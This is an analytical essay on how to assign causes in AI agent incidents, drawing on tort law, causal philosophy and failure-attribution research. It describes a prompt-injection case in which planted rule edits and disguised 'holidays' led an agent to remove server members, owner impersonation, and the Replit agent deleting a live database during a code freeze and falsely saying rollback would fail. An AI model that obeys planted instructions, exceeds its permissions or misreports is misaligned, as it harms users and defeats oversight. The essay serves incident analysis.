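Common-law courts used to favour the latest point of control over the earliest. Under the doctrine of last clear chance, a careless claimant could still win if the defendant had the final opportunity to avoid the harm. In *Davies v Mann* (1842), the claimant had left his donkey on a public road with its forefeet tied, and the defendant's wagon ran it over. The claimant won because the wagon's driver could have avoided the donkey by taking ordinary care. Most US states have since replaced the doctrine with rules that divide damages according to fault.

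The NTSB's probable cause for the Tempe crash also came late in the sequence, with the operator, who was the last person who could have braked. The earliest point someone could control would be well before that evening, perhaps Uber's decision to remove the second person from its test cars.

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, choose a point between these extremes. They studied 170 failed agent runs and marked every failure, including those the agent later corrected, then chose the earliest one it did not recover from. Agents can make many mistakes in one run, so this rule excludes a lot of them. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the annotators marked 295 failures. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, similarly ask at what point a failure became inevitable.

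Asking which step first made recovery impossible works better for a task with a right answer than for an attack. In the constitution incident, Ash refused about half of Negev's requests before it gave in. The removals were avoidable until Ash carried them out, so the step that made recovery impossible was almost the same as the harm.

Wang and colleagues choose the cause closest to the agent's decision, which can be later than the earliest point someone could control. If an agent deletes the wrong database after receiving an unclear task, they record "wrong target". Under the earliest-controllable-point rule, the primary cause would be the unclear task, provided the user could have seen the ambiguity. This is a sensible choice for a catalogue, because public reports usually describe what an agent did but often leave out what led up to it. Under their rule, the primary cause of the constitution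 incident would be step 5, where Ash decided whether to follow the edited document.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most easily, regardless of when that party could have acted. A user could prevent many agent accidents by checking every action, but that would take away most of the benefit of having an agent. A developer who adds one confirmation prompt before deletions protects all users and is probably the cheapest cost avoider, wherever the prompt falls in the sequence. Calabresi's test accounts for the burden of preventing harm, while the earliest-controllable-point rule can select a party that could have prevented it only with absurd expense or effort. However, reviewers rarely know how much money or effort the alternatives would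 have required.

### Software that looks for the decisive step

Researchers have built a version of the rule into software. In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible. Most of this work is on systems where several agents share a task, and the failure is usually a wrong answer rather than damage.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition of a primary cause that later work has adopted. An agent's mistake in a failed run is a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps unchanged and adjusting the later ones accordingly, would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the primary cause.

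This is close to the earliest controllable point, but it doesn't require that anyone had the knowledge, authority or means to act differently. It also limits the candidates to agents whose steps appear in the log, which rules out causes such as a badly chosen permission or an attacker's edit to a web page.

The definition is also less precise than it looks. If the later steps may change until they are correct, then correcting the first mistake will rescue almost any run, even if the agents had already overcome that mistake. Barke and colleagues found a label of this kind. The coordinating agent had already recovered from the labeled step by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an invented file error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues explain that when several agents had erred, human annotators had to pick out the most severe mistakes,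 which were not necessarily the earliest.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring web searches, files and calculation. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels. In 2025 the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Models identified the agent most accurately when shown the whole log, and the step most accurately when shown the log one step at a time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for all methods.

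Those figures are now out of date. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) convert the log into a graph that links subtasks, agents and steps by what each passed to the next. Their system, CHIEF, writes acceptance criteria for each subtask, works backwards from the subtasks that fail them, and narrows the search to an agent and then a step. It discards errors that the agents later corrected, which avoids the kind of label that Barke and colleagues criticise.

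*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also begins with a graph of which steps used which earlier information. It marks suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and how later steps handled it. It then uses a model to judge whether a correct alternative was feasible at each candidate step and whether that alternative would have turned failure into success. The feasibility check is the closest this software comes to assessing an agent's means.

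Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested current models with only a direct prompt in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026). The table gives the share of Who&When failures for which each method identified the exact step.

| Method | Short logs (at most 10 steps) | Long logs (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o, best single method | 25.5% | 8.8% |
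| Wang, Wu and colleagues, CHIEF | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 52.7% for both kinds together | |

General-purpose models have caught up with a purpose-built method in less than a year, though the tests did not all use the same logs. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report for long logs are consistent with a test set of 28, so each log counts for about 3.6 percentage points and the two models differ there by one log. DeFA reached 80.3% on 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. Those logs contain deliberately inserted errors, so the point where each failure began is known.

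Zheng and colleagues also found that small models hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. Qwen 7B identified the right step in 12.7% of short logs when prompted one step at a time, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6%. Because the classifier learned from the benchmark's labels, it may have learned the annotators' habits as well as the causes of failure.

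The labels may be part of the problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct step. If the agents start with code, an analyst who thinks they should have searched the web first will see an error, while an analyst who accepts starting with code will not. An accuracy of 50% therefore means agreement with one defensible label in half the cases, and some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible too.

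### Steps 12, 16 and 19

The methods also differ in how they choose when more than one step qualifies. Deng and colleagues give the example of a question about how many films two rankings have in common. At step 12, an agent named WebSurfer retrieves a table with one of the rankings. At step 16, another agent, Assistant, compares the two top tens. It overlooks *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in the table, and includes *Wonder Woman 1984*, which is just below it. At step 19, the system answers five instead of six.

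Step 16 is the primary cause according to both DeFA and the human label. Step 12 is ruled out because the table was right, and step 19 only passes on the wrong count. A reviewer looking for the last clear chance to prevent the failure might still choose step 19 if the system could have checked the count before answering.

Now suppose that WebSurfer had lost the *Demon Slayer* row at step 12, and that Assistant could have noticed the gap in the numbering at step 16. Correcting either step would produce the right answer. In this invented variant, the rules separate:

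- Under the definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues, the answer is step 12, the earlier of the two decisive errors. Barke and colleagues' rule gives the same result, because the agents never recovered from the lost row.
- DeFA could still select step 16. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest, but when several steps qualify, their model compares how directly each explains the failure and how good the evidence is.
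- *DCFA* (2026) has a tie-break for failures that no single correction would fully repair: choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most. It does not help here, where either correction repairs everything.
- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises attributing the first upstream failure that the log can support. That is step 12 if the log includes the original web page, and step 16 if it holds only the damaged table.

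The last of these is the most useful for an incident reviewer because it ties the answer to evidence. A reviewer who suspects an earlier cause but cannot document it should record the suspicion and name the earliest step that the log supports as the primary cause.

### Who could have stopped the constitution incident?

Attribution software would look for the cause of the constitution incident among Ash's own steps. The full rule also covers people who made decisions before Ash acted. The table applies the rule to four parties, treating the removal of members in step 7 as the harm.

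| Party | Earliest candidate | Knowledge, authority and means | Would acting have prevented the removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training Kimi K2.5, before step 1 | The general danger was public, but no complete remedy existed | Not shown |
| Framework developer | Designing how OpenClaw agents use their memory files, before step 1 | Could have required the owner's approval for new standing rules | Probably, if the owner had left the requirement switched on |
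| Owner | Opening Ash to non-owners, step 1 | All three, given OpenClaw's security advice | Yes, by this route |
| Agent | Agreeing to write the rules, step 2 | Could refuse, but may not have recognised that it should | Only if it had kept refusing |

The model provider may not have had the means to prevent the harm. Shapira and colleagues separate contingent failures, which better engineering would probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. They classify a model's inability to distinguish instructions from data as fundamental and give the constitution attack as an example. Better training might have made Ash refuse more often, but Negev responded to refusals by revising the document and trying again. The provider passes only if the reviewer relaxes step 3 from "would have prevented the harm" to "would have made it less likely".

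The framework developer is a stronger candidate for having controlled the earliest point. The developer could have designed OpenClaw to block storing links to pages that strangers can edit, or to prompt the owner first. That would have interrupted the sequence at step 3. But the developer could not have made anyone use this safeguard, and the research team, which had already overridden the framework's defaults on command-line access, might have disabled it as well.

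The owner's choices were the most clearly within someone's control. Whoever configured Ash could have followed OpenClaw's advice and kept untrusted people off its channels. They could also have required approval before Ash removed anybody. The study was meant to expose the agents to strangers, so this is not a criticism of the team. A company that set up an agent the same way would have the same earliest controllable point, but less justification for the setup.

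Whether Ash counts as a party depends on what the reviewer wants to change. Ash cannot bear responsibility, but engineers can change how it behaves, and for them step 2 is the natural candidate. The evidence for step 2 is thin, because nothing in the case study shows that Ash would ever have declined to write rules with a non-owner. The evidence is much better by step 5, where Ash's refusals show that it had some capacity to refuse. A reviewer who requires proof that Ash could have acted differently would choose step 5 as the agent's earliest controllable point.

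The earliest point someone could control therefore ranges from before step 1 to step 5, depending on the party and on how strictly the reviewer applies the checks. If all four parties are eligible and "probably" is enough for step 3, the framework developer comes first. If the review covers only the organisation that ran the agent, the earliest point is step 1. A review can report more than one of these results, since each is useful to the party it concerns. It misleads readers only if it presents one of them as the cause for everybody.

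### Objections to the rule

The search for an earlier point can go on indefinitely. The decision to run the study came before step 1, and the release of OpenClaw and the training of the model came before that. People could have decided each of these differently. Without a limit, the primary cause of every agent incident would be the decision to build agents.

A reviewer can prevent this by fixing the party and the time boundary before examining the evidence, for example "decisions by the organisation that ran the agent, from configuration until it discovered the harm". The boundary partly determines the answer, but it is stated openly, so anyone who disagrees can move it and repeat the procedure. The third step also limits long searches, because each additional link between a decision and the harm makes it less certain that a different decision would have prevented the harm, as in the Australian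 Transport Safety Bureau's shift roster example.

Hindsight is a harder problem. Once reviewers know how an incident ended, the warning signs look clearer than they were, and reviewers may assume people had knowledge or options that nobody had. They should therefore accept only evidence that existed at the time, such as documentation, earlier incidents and the permissions in force. For the constitution incident, Shapira and colleagues cite work from 2023 that had already demonstrated prompt injection through outside content. Reviewers would still need to check whether OpenClaw's advice predates Ash's set-up.

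Someone can foresee the general danger without foreseeing the specific trick. Negev presented instructions as recurring holidays, such as an "Agents' Security Test Day", because these looked less suspicious than explicit rules. Nobody setting up Ash could reasonably have predicted that. A filter for fake holidays therefore fails the knowledge check, but a limit on who may give Ash rules passes because it would have worked against any wording.

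The rule also favours causes that are easy to fix. When some managers at Savannah River asked why the system had no category for an operator who "just goofed up", Paradies and Busch replied that over 80% of events came from problems that management could fix, and that they had designed the system for this larger, more fixable category. They give no data for the figure. Fermilab (2022), a US physics laboratory, still applies this preference in its procedures, which define an apparent cause as one that corrective action can fix.

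For AI agents, this bias could hide the most important weakness. If no one can yet make a model separate instructions from data, that defect never qualifies as a primary cause. A year's incident reports would then blame hundreds of owners for carelessness without identifying the underlying problem. *What is Root Cause Analysis?* (Paradies, 2006, web page since updated) describes a partial remedy. In 2008 his company, TapRooT, removed the reference to management's control from its definition of a root cause, which became a missing best practice or a failure to apply knowledge that would have prevented the problem. The new definition covers problems that one organisation's managers can't fix, but it still excludes those that nobody knows how to solve. A separate field for conditions that no party could control at the time would keep these problems in the record.

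Finally, an account based on this rule can leave out the attacker. Negev wrote the ban list and kept revising the document until Ash obeyed, but is not in the table above. Adding Negev would not change the primary cause, because the owner's decision in step 1 came before anything Negev did. The rule therefore ranks a careless set-up above a deliberate attack merely because the set-up came first. Many people would find that perverse, and courts often treat a deliberate wrongful act as breaking the chain of causation from earlier carelessness.

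The order makes sense for preventing failures, because an owner can restrict access but cannot control what strangers try, though it makes much less sense for assigning blame. A form can avoid this confusion by recording the attacker and the root cause separately, as Wang and colleagues do. In their catalogue, 62 of the 72 eligible incidents that caused real-world harm had no attacker. When there is one, the answer again depends on whose control is considered. If Negev had been an outsider rather than a researcher in a test, Discord could have applied the same procedure to what it controls and named the attacker's account as the primary cause.

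## What do counterfactual tests show when several causes were needed?

The third step of the earliest-controllable-point rule is a but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases.

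A counterfactual test is good at excluding factors that made no difference. If an agent would have leaked the files in any weather, the weather was not a cause. But the test has only two results, pass and fail, so it cannot rank the causes that pass. When an agent leaks private files because it read a hostile email and had access to the files, both causes pass, since removing either one would have prevented the leak.

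The same is true of failed safeguards. If a filter and an approval prompt both failed, and either would have stopped the harm if it had worked, then each failure was necessary for the harm. An owner whose five safeguards all failed therefore has more but-for causes to list than an owner whose only safeguard failed, but the number of causes doesn't show who was careless.

### When either cause was enough

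The test gives worse results when two causes were each sufficient, because it then counts neither, as in the earlier database example. In an invented case, an agent reads a web page with a planted instruction to delete a folder, and a stranger asks for the same deletion in chat. The agent would have obeyed either one alone, so neither passes the test, yet the folder would have survived if both had been absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the legal equivalent, in which two huntsmen independently shoot the same person at the same moment, and neither seems to count as a cause under the but-for test.

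The but-for test also fails when one cause acts before another can, which philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose the agent follows the planted instruction and deletes the folder at 9:00, and the stranger's request arrives at 9:05. The test correctly rules out the request as a cause. But it also rules out the instruction, which plainly did cause the deletion, because without the instruction the agent would have deleted the folder five minutes later in response to the request.

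If a reviewer describes the harm more exactly, as "the deletion at 9:00", the instruction passes the test, but so does a slow network connection that delayed the deletion by a second. The finer description also doesn't help when both orders take effect at the same moment. The philosopher J. L. Mackie preferred to treat the two sufficient causes together as the cause. That is adequate for an incident report that only has to list what happened, but a court has to establish each party's responsibility separately.

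### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal theorists have a more general repair, the NESS test, whose name stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the idea in their book *Causation in the Law*, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it. The reviewer looks for a group of things that actually happened and that were together enough for the harm, then checks whether the group would still have been enough without the suspected cause. Formally, C is a cause of E if there is a set G such that:

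- every member of G actually occurred, and C is one of them;
- G is sufficient for E;
- G without C is not sufficient for E.

In the deletion case, one such set contains the planted instruction and the agent's permission to delete files, and another contains the stranger's request and the same permission. All three are therefore causes. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, treat the but-for test as a corollary of the NESS test and say it works only when no second sufficient cause was present. Wright (2021) writes in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly do once they learn of it. Wright is the test's leading advocate, so others might describe its reception more cautiously.

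The weak point of Wright's test is the word "sufficient". Halpern discusses a story in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots and kills her before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set any more sufficient, because once Pamela has drunk the tea she dies either way.

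The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a further objection: that sufficiency depends on reliable generalisations, which decisions rarely follow. It also applies to AI agents, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. A reviewer who uses the NESS test on an agent therefore has to replace "was sufficient for the harm" with "made the harm very likely", and say how likely.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

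Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoid the undefined word by starting from an explicit model. The analyst lists the relevant variables and writes an equation for how each depends on the others. Let P be 1 if the planted instruction is present, R be 1 if the stranger makes the request, and D be 1 if the agent deletes the folder. Then D = max(P, R) if either the instruction or the request is enough, and D = min(P, R) if the agent needs both.

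In plain words, the planted instruction is a cause if the deletion depends on it in some permitted variation of what happened, such as one where the stranger stays silent. The definition restricts which variations count, so that an analyst can't turn a bystander into a cause by imagining a different world. In full, X = x is an actual cause of a harm φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
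- **AC2.** The variables divide into a group Z, which contains X and the path from X to the harm, and a group W of everything else. There are values x′ for X and w for W such that (a) φ does not happen if X is x′ and W is w, and (b) φ does happen if X is x, even when only some of W take the values w and any of the other variables in Z keep the values they actually had.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no part of it would satisfy the other conditions alone.

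We test the planted instruction, P, by putting R in W and setting R to 0. The folder then survives if P = 0, and the agent deletes it if P = 1, so P is a cause. The same argument with P and R swapped shows that R is also a cause.

The definition also handles the 9:05 version, but only if the model has variables for which order removed the folder. The stranger's request removed nothing. If the analyst holds that fact fixed, as part (b) requires, and imagines that the planted instruction was absent, the folder survives despite the request, so the request is not a cause. Halpern concludes that a model must contain something that differs depending on which candidate did the damage. For an agent, that might be a log showing what the agent had read before each command. Without such a record, a reviewer cannot tell which order caused the deletion and which arrived too late.

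Halpern and Pearl have revised their definition several times. Halpern's latest simplification, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), allows a test to hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, when either order was enough, the pair is the cause and each order is only part of it. Halpern concedes there that nobody can prove a definition of causation is the right one, only that it is useful. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), he gives conditions under which a NESS-style definition matches the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all the examples that he and Pearl had considered meet them.

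However, every result depends on the causal model. Only variables that the model's equations explain can be causes, so if a reviewer treats a language model's inability to separate instructions from data as a background condition, the analysis cannot identify it as a cause. The earliest-controllable-point rule also misses it, for a different reason. Halpern regards the dependence on a model as an advantage because it turns a dispute about the word "cause" into a dispute about how the world works.

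### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility to the definition. A cause's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the harm depends directly on that cause. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each vote has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

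For each of the two deletion orders, removing the other order is the only change needed, so each has a degree of 1/2. Causes that were all necessary each have a degree of 1, so they tie again. The measure produces a ranking only when some causes had substitutes and others had none. For example, neither order could have worked without the agent's permission to delete files, so the permission has a degree of 1 and each order only 1/2.

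That ranking helps someone choose a fix, because removing the permission stops both orders, but it is a poor guide to fault. If four more strangers had asked for the same deletion, the responsibility of each of the six orders would drop to 1/6, although nobody had behaved any better. Chockler and Halpern say that their measure ignores intentions, and they define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew. In a firing squad of ten where nobody knows which rifle holds the only live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An analyst can also calculate blame from what a party ought to have known, such as published security advice.

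### The accident investigator's version

Why–Because Analysis, which investigators have used on aviation, rail, marine and computer accidents, turns counterfactual tests into a procedure. The analyst draws a graph of the factors behind an accident and applies two tests to its links. The first is whether the effect could have occurred without a given cause. The second is whether the listed causes together were enough to guarantee the effect, and if they were not, something is missing from the graph.

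The second test makes the method stricter than a list of but-for causes. For example, a graph fails this test if it explains a deletion by "the agent read a planted instruction", since many agents read such instructions and ignore them. The investigator then has to keep looking. The method still has trouble when two causes were each sufficient, because neither was necessary. It also does not rank the factors it finds.

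In such a graph, a chain of true causal links does not always make its first event a cause of its last. In Halpern's medical example, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, so a second doctor does not treat him on Tuesday. Two doses would have killed him, so the missing second dose is a cause of his being alive on Wednesday. But the Monday treatment is not a cause of his being alive, because without it he would have had a single dose on Tuesday and lived. Reviewers should therefore check the whole path from the suspected cause to the harm as well as each link.

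### A worked example with invented numbers

Real agents rarely behave in the same way every time, so a cause usually changes how often harm occurs. The following example is invented. An agent looks after a company's shared folder, and the harm is that it deletes client files when it should not. Three factors can each be present or absent:

- **I (injection):** a document in the folder contains a planted instruction to delete the files.
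- **S (poor self-knowledge):** the agent wrongly believes it has made a backup.
- **A (authority confusion):** the agent accepts orders from anyone in the chat.

| Factors present | Share of runs that end in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0 |
| S | 0 |
| A | 0.1 |
| I and S | 0.2 |
| I and A | 0.5 |
| S and A | 0.1 |
| I, S and A | 0.9 |

The natural way to rank the three factors is to remove each one while keeping the other two, but this counts harm that needed several factors once for each of them. Without the injection, the rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 0.8. The drop is 0.7 without authority confusion and 0.4 without poor self-knowledge, so injection ranks first. Together the drops add up to 1.9, more than twice the original rate of 0.9.

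*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes this double-counting in agent failures that need two bad steps. When each step is tested while the other stays bad, each appears fully responsible, and the two effects sum to about 2. Shah's remedy is the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The analyst adds the factors one by one in every possible order, credits each with the rise in harm when it is added, and averages each factor's credit across the orders.

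| Order of adding | Credit to I | Credit to S | Credit to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, S, A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| I, A, S | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| S, I, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| S, A, I | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, I, S | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A, S, I | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.37** | **0.17** | **0.37** |

Before rounding, the averages sum to exactly 0.9. Injection and authority confusion now tie. Removing one factor from the full set measures only what it adds when it joins last, where injection adds 0.8 and authority confusion adds 0.7. Authority confusion makes up that difference when each joins first, because it does a little damage by itself (0.1), while injection does none without the agent's other faults. In the middle position, both add the same total.

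A reviewer who asked only what each factor would do to an otherwise sound agent would rank authority confusion first. The three rankings have different uses. The drop from removing a factor predicts the effect of making that one fix to the current agent, so a company can use it to decide what to change, provided the change is possible. Nobody can remove every planted instruction from the web, for example. The Shapley shares suit someone who must divide the whole harm among the factors without counting any of it twice.

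Shah checked the method on an artificial model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to an irrelevant step, close to the even split that the model implied. This shows that the calculation works when the answer is known, but it doesn't show that a real agent's failures divide so neatly. The method also needs a harm rate for every combination of factors, which means eight rates for three factors and 1,024 for ten. Reviewers can get real rates only by rerunning the agent under each combination.

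Even exact rates leave some doubt about a single incident. Suppose all three factors are present on 100 occasions, and 90 of those end in harm. If 50 of the 100 would have ended in harm without poor self-knowledge, then it was necessary in at least 40 and at most 50 of the 90 harmful cases, or 44% to 56%. A reviewer who knew every rate in the table therefore still could not say whether it was necessary in the incident under review. The same reasoning gives 78% to 89% for authority confusion and 89% to 100% for injection.

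### Which cause people pick

Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for singling out one of many true causes as "the" cause. Experiments have found that people do this in fairly regular ways, using norms as well as counterfactuals. Some philosophers had earlier thought the practice arbitrary. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis dismissed causal selection as "invidious discrimination".

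In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discuss an experiment about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take the pens, but professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later she has no pen for an important message. Both acts were needed for the problem. Participants gave an average rating of 5.2 out of 7 to the statement that the professor caused it, but disagreed that the assistant did. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that such judgements are useful because they direct attention to the factor that somebody should change.

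Hart and Honoré observed that people prefer to name abnormal conditions and deliberate human acts as causes. We say that a spark caused a fire and leave out the oxygen. Germund Hesslow added in a 1988 essay, *The Problem of Causal Selection*, that the choice depends on what we compare the event with. If one agent on a server leaked files and identical agents on the same server did not, the hostile email that only the first agent received explains the difference. If agents at one company leaked files and agents at another received the same emails but did not, the companies' access rules may explain the difference.

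The preference for the abnormal cause can also reverse. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews research in which people favoured the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes, but the normal one when either was enough. In cases of pre-emption, where one event did the damage before another could, norms made no difference, and people gave the first event the highest rating and the second a rating of zero. Quillien and Lucas (2023) propose that people select causes by imagining other ways things could have gone, which would explain why both norms and causal structure affect their choices.

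Norms also help with omissions. Halpern imagines a hospital where none of the 100 doctors treats a sick patient. Any of them could have, so all 100 failures are causes under the counterfactual test. People name only the doctor assigned to the patient, because the others had no reason to act. Similarly, everyone on a chat server could have warned an agent's owner about a suspicious request, but a reviewer would normally consider only whoever was assigned to watch.

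Selecting the most abnormal factor has a serious drawback for AI agents, because it tends to hide weaknesses they all share. Woodward cites evidence that people do not count a factor as a cause if it is always present, as oxygen is. Every current language model receives instructions and data in the same form, so reviewers will tend to overlook that weakness and name the unusual email. Reviewers could also start to overlook risky configurations once enough companies use them. Halpern warns that an analyst who may decide what is normal can keep almost any cause from counting as one under the formal definition, so a reviewer should state the norm that guided the choice.

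### Should a deliberate attack displace the other causes?

In Hart and Honoré's approach, a later deliberate act meant to cause the harm can displace earlier carelessness as the cause. Halpern gives an example based on a 1910 case, in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne's spill is a cause of the fire if Bob was merely careless, but it no longer counts as one in law if he acted maliciously. On this view, the attacker would be the primary cause of every agent incident that involves an attacker.

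Many people share this intuition. According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, law students usually begin by thinking that the mugger should answer for a mugging, not somebody who failed to prevent it. Honoré also argued that people need this limit to have achievements of their own. If every necessary contribution counted equally, a student's exam success would belong just as much to the parents, the teachers and whoever paid the grant.

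The objection is that defences exist to stop foreseeable attacks. The Supreme Court of California has quoted a relevant rule from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. If the likelihood of someone else's act is what made a person's conduct negligent, that act does not free the person from liability, even when it is criminal. In *Johnston v. Harris*, the plaintiff argued that a landlord's poor lighting and locks had made a criminal assault more likely, and the court held that this rule and related ones were relevant. Like a lock, an agent's access controls need to work when someone tries to get past them.

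How far this objection applies depends on how a reviewer describes the risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone wrongly blocks a path and forces a walker onto a dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker slips in, the harm is within the risk. If a passer-by throws the walker in, the harm may be outside it, unless the risk is described as "ending up in the canal". Negev's holidays were likewise foreseeable only under a broad description, as one more way for a stranger to give an agent orders. Reviewers should describe the risk at the level of detail at which a defence would have worked.

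Wright and Puppe avoid the dispute by separating causation from legal responsibility. They treat an unexpected intervening act as a reason to limit liability, not as evidence that the earlier conduct wasn't a cause. This is the better approach for incident reviews. A malicious act may change who is liable, but the missing access control was as necessary for the harm as it would have been if the stranger had asked innocently.

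If reviewers applied the rule about deliberate acts to the agent as well, the primary cause would be the agent rather than the attacker who tricked it, because the agent made the last decision before the harm. The law avoids this odd result between people, since someone who deceives another person into acting can still be said to have caused the act. A reviewer can take the same view of a deceived agent without deciding whether agents act voluntarily.

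### The constitution incident under three models

The removals in step 7 resemble the invented deletion case, because Ash had seen both a planted text and a request. According to Shapira and colleagues, Negev asked Ash to enforce the planted table of bans as the server's owner. Three simple models fit these facts, and the table in this section gives the degree of responsibility each implies for the removals.

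| How Ash would have behaved | Planted ban table | Negev's request | Opening Ash to non-owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needed both the table and the request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either would have been enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| The request alone was enough and the table alone was not | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The planted text could therefore be a full cause, one of two substitutes or no cause. Opening Ash to non-owners has a degree of 1 in every row, because without it neither the text nor the request would have reached Ash. It is therefore the safest to list as a cause, but that doesn't make it the primary cause, because the request also has a degree of 1 under two of the models.

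Other episodes in the study offer some evidence about how Ash responds to a plain request. In a new private channel, a non-owner who had copied the display name of Ash's owner, Chris, got Ash to delete its memory and configuration files without using a planted document. After the main two-week study, Natalie posed as Chris and had Ash email its contacts a false accusation against an invented person. But both people impersonated Chris, which Negev did not do. When another non-owner repeatedly asked for sensitive information about other users, Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. Refusals are weak evidence about what Ash would never do, because several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. These episodes make each of the three models plausible for some kind of request, but in none of them did anyone ask Ash to ban people without a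 constitution.

Chris may also have contributed directly. When another researcher pressed Ash to leave the server, Chris told Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. If this happened before the removals, Ash had some reason to think it was allowed to remove people, and the owner's words should be considered as a possible primary cause. A reviewer would want to know whether Ash would have enforced the bans without that encouragement.

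The effect of better self-knowledge is also uncertain. An alert after each edit would have notified Ash that its rules had changed, but Ash might have read the alert and obeyed anyway.

Selection doesn't settle the matter either, because the cause that stands out depends on the comparison. It is Ash's openness to strangers if we compare Ash with an agent set up according to OpenClaw's security advice, but Negev's attempt to manipulate it if we compare the same Ash on a day when nobody tried to. To choose between the three models, someone would have to give Ash the request alone, the ban table alone, and both together, several times each.

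## Can a suspected cause be tested by running the agent again?

An engineer can come close to rerunning an AI agent's failure with one thing changed. Accident investigators can test a broken part or fly the last minutes of a flight in a simulator, but they cannot put the same crew back in the same cockpit. An agent's next action depends on the text its model receives and on the state of the machine it works on, and an engineer can copy both. The model has no memory of earlier attempts unless somebody supplies one, so the engineer can repeat the same decision a hundred times. A replay is a repeat, from the start or from one step, with one element changed.

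A single rerun proves little, because agents vary from run to run. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, reran 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems without fixing anything. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, only 68% of the full reruns showed the same failure. The figure rose to 81% when they fed the system its recorded results up to a chosen point and let it continue. If a reviewer removes a suspected cause, reruns the agent once and sees no failure, the removal may have prevented the failure or the agent may have behaved differently by chance. The reviewer needs to compare many runs with the suspected cause and many without it.

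### The Replit deletion as an experiment

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had told Replit's coding agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). During the code freeze, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several fixes, including automatic separation of development and live databases.

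A reviewer could blame the agent for ignoring the freeze or blame the shared database. In November 2026 Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation with ROGUE-AI, their framework for replicating reported incidents. They treat a report as a causal claim with five parts, which in the Replit case are:

- **T**, the task: fix a bug in a demo application;
- **E**, the environment: a code repository under a freeze;
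- **H**, the hazard that the report blames: tests that use the live database;
- **a\***, the action: running the tests;
- **h**, the harm: the loss of live records.

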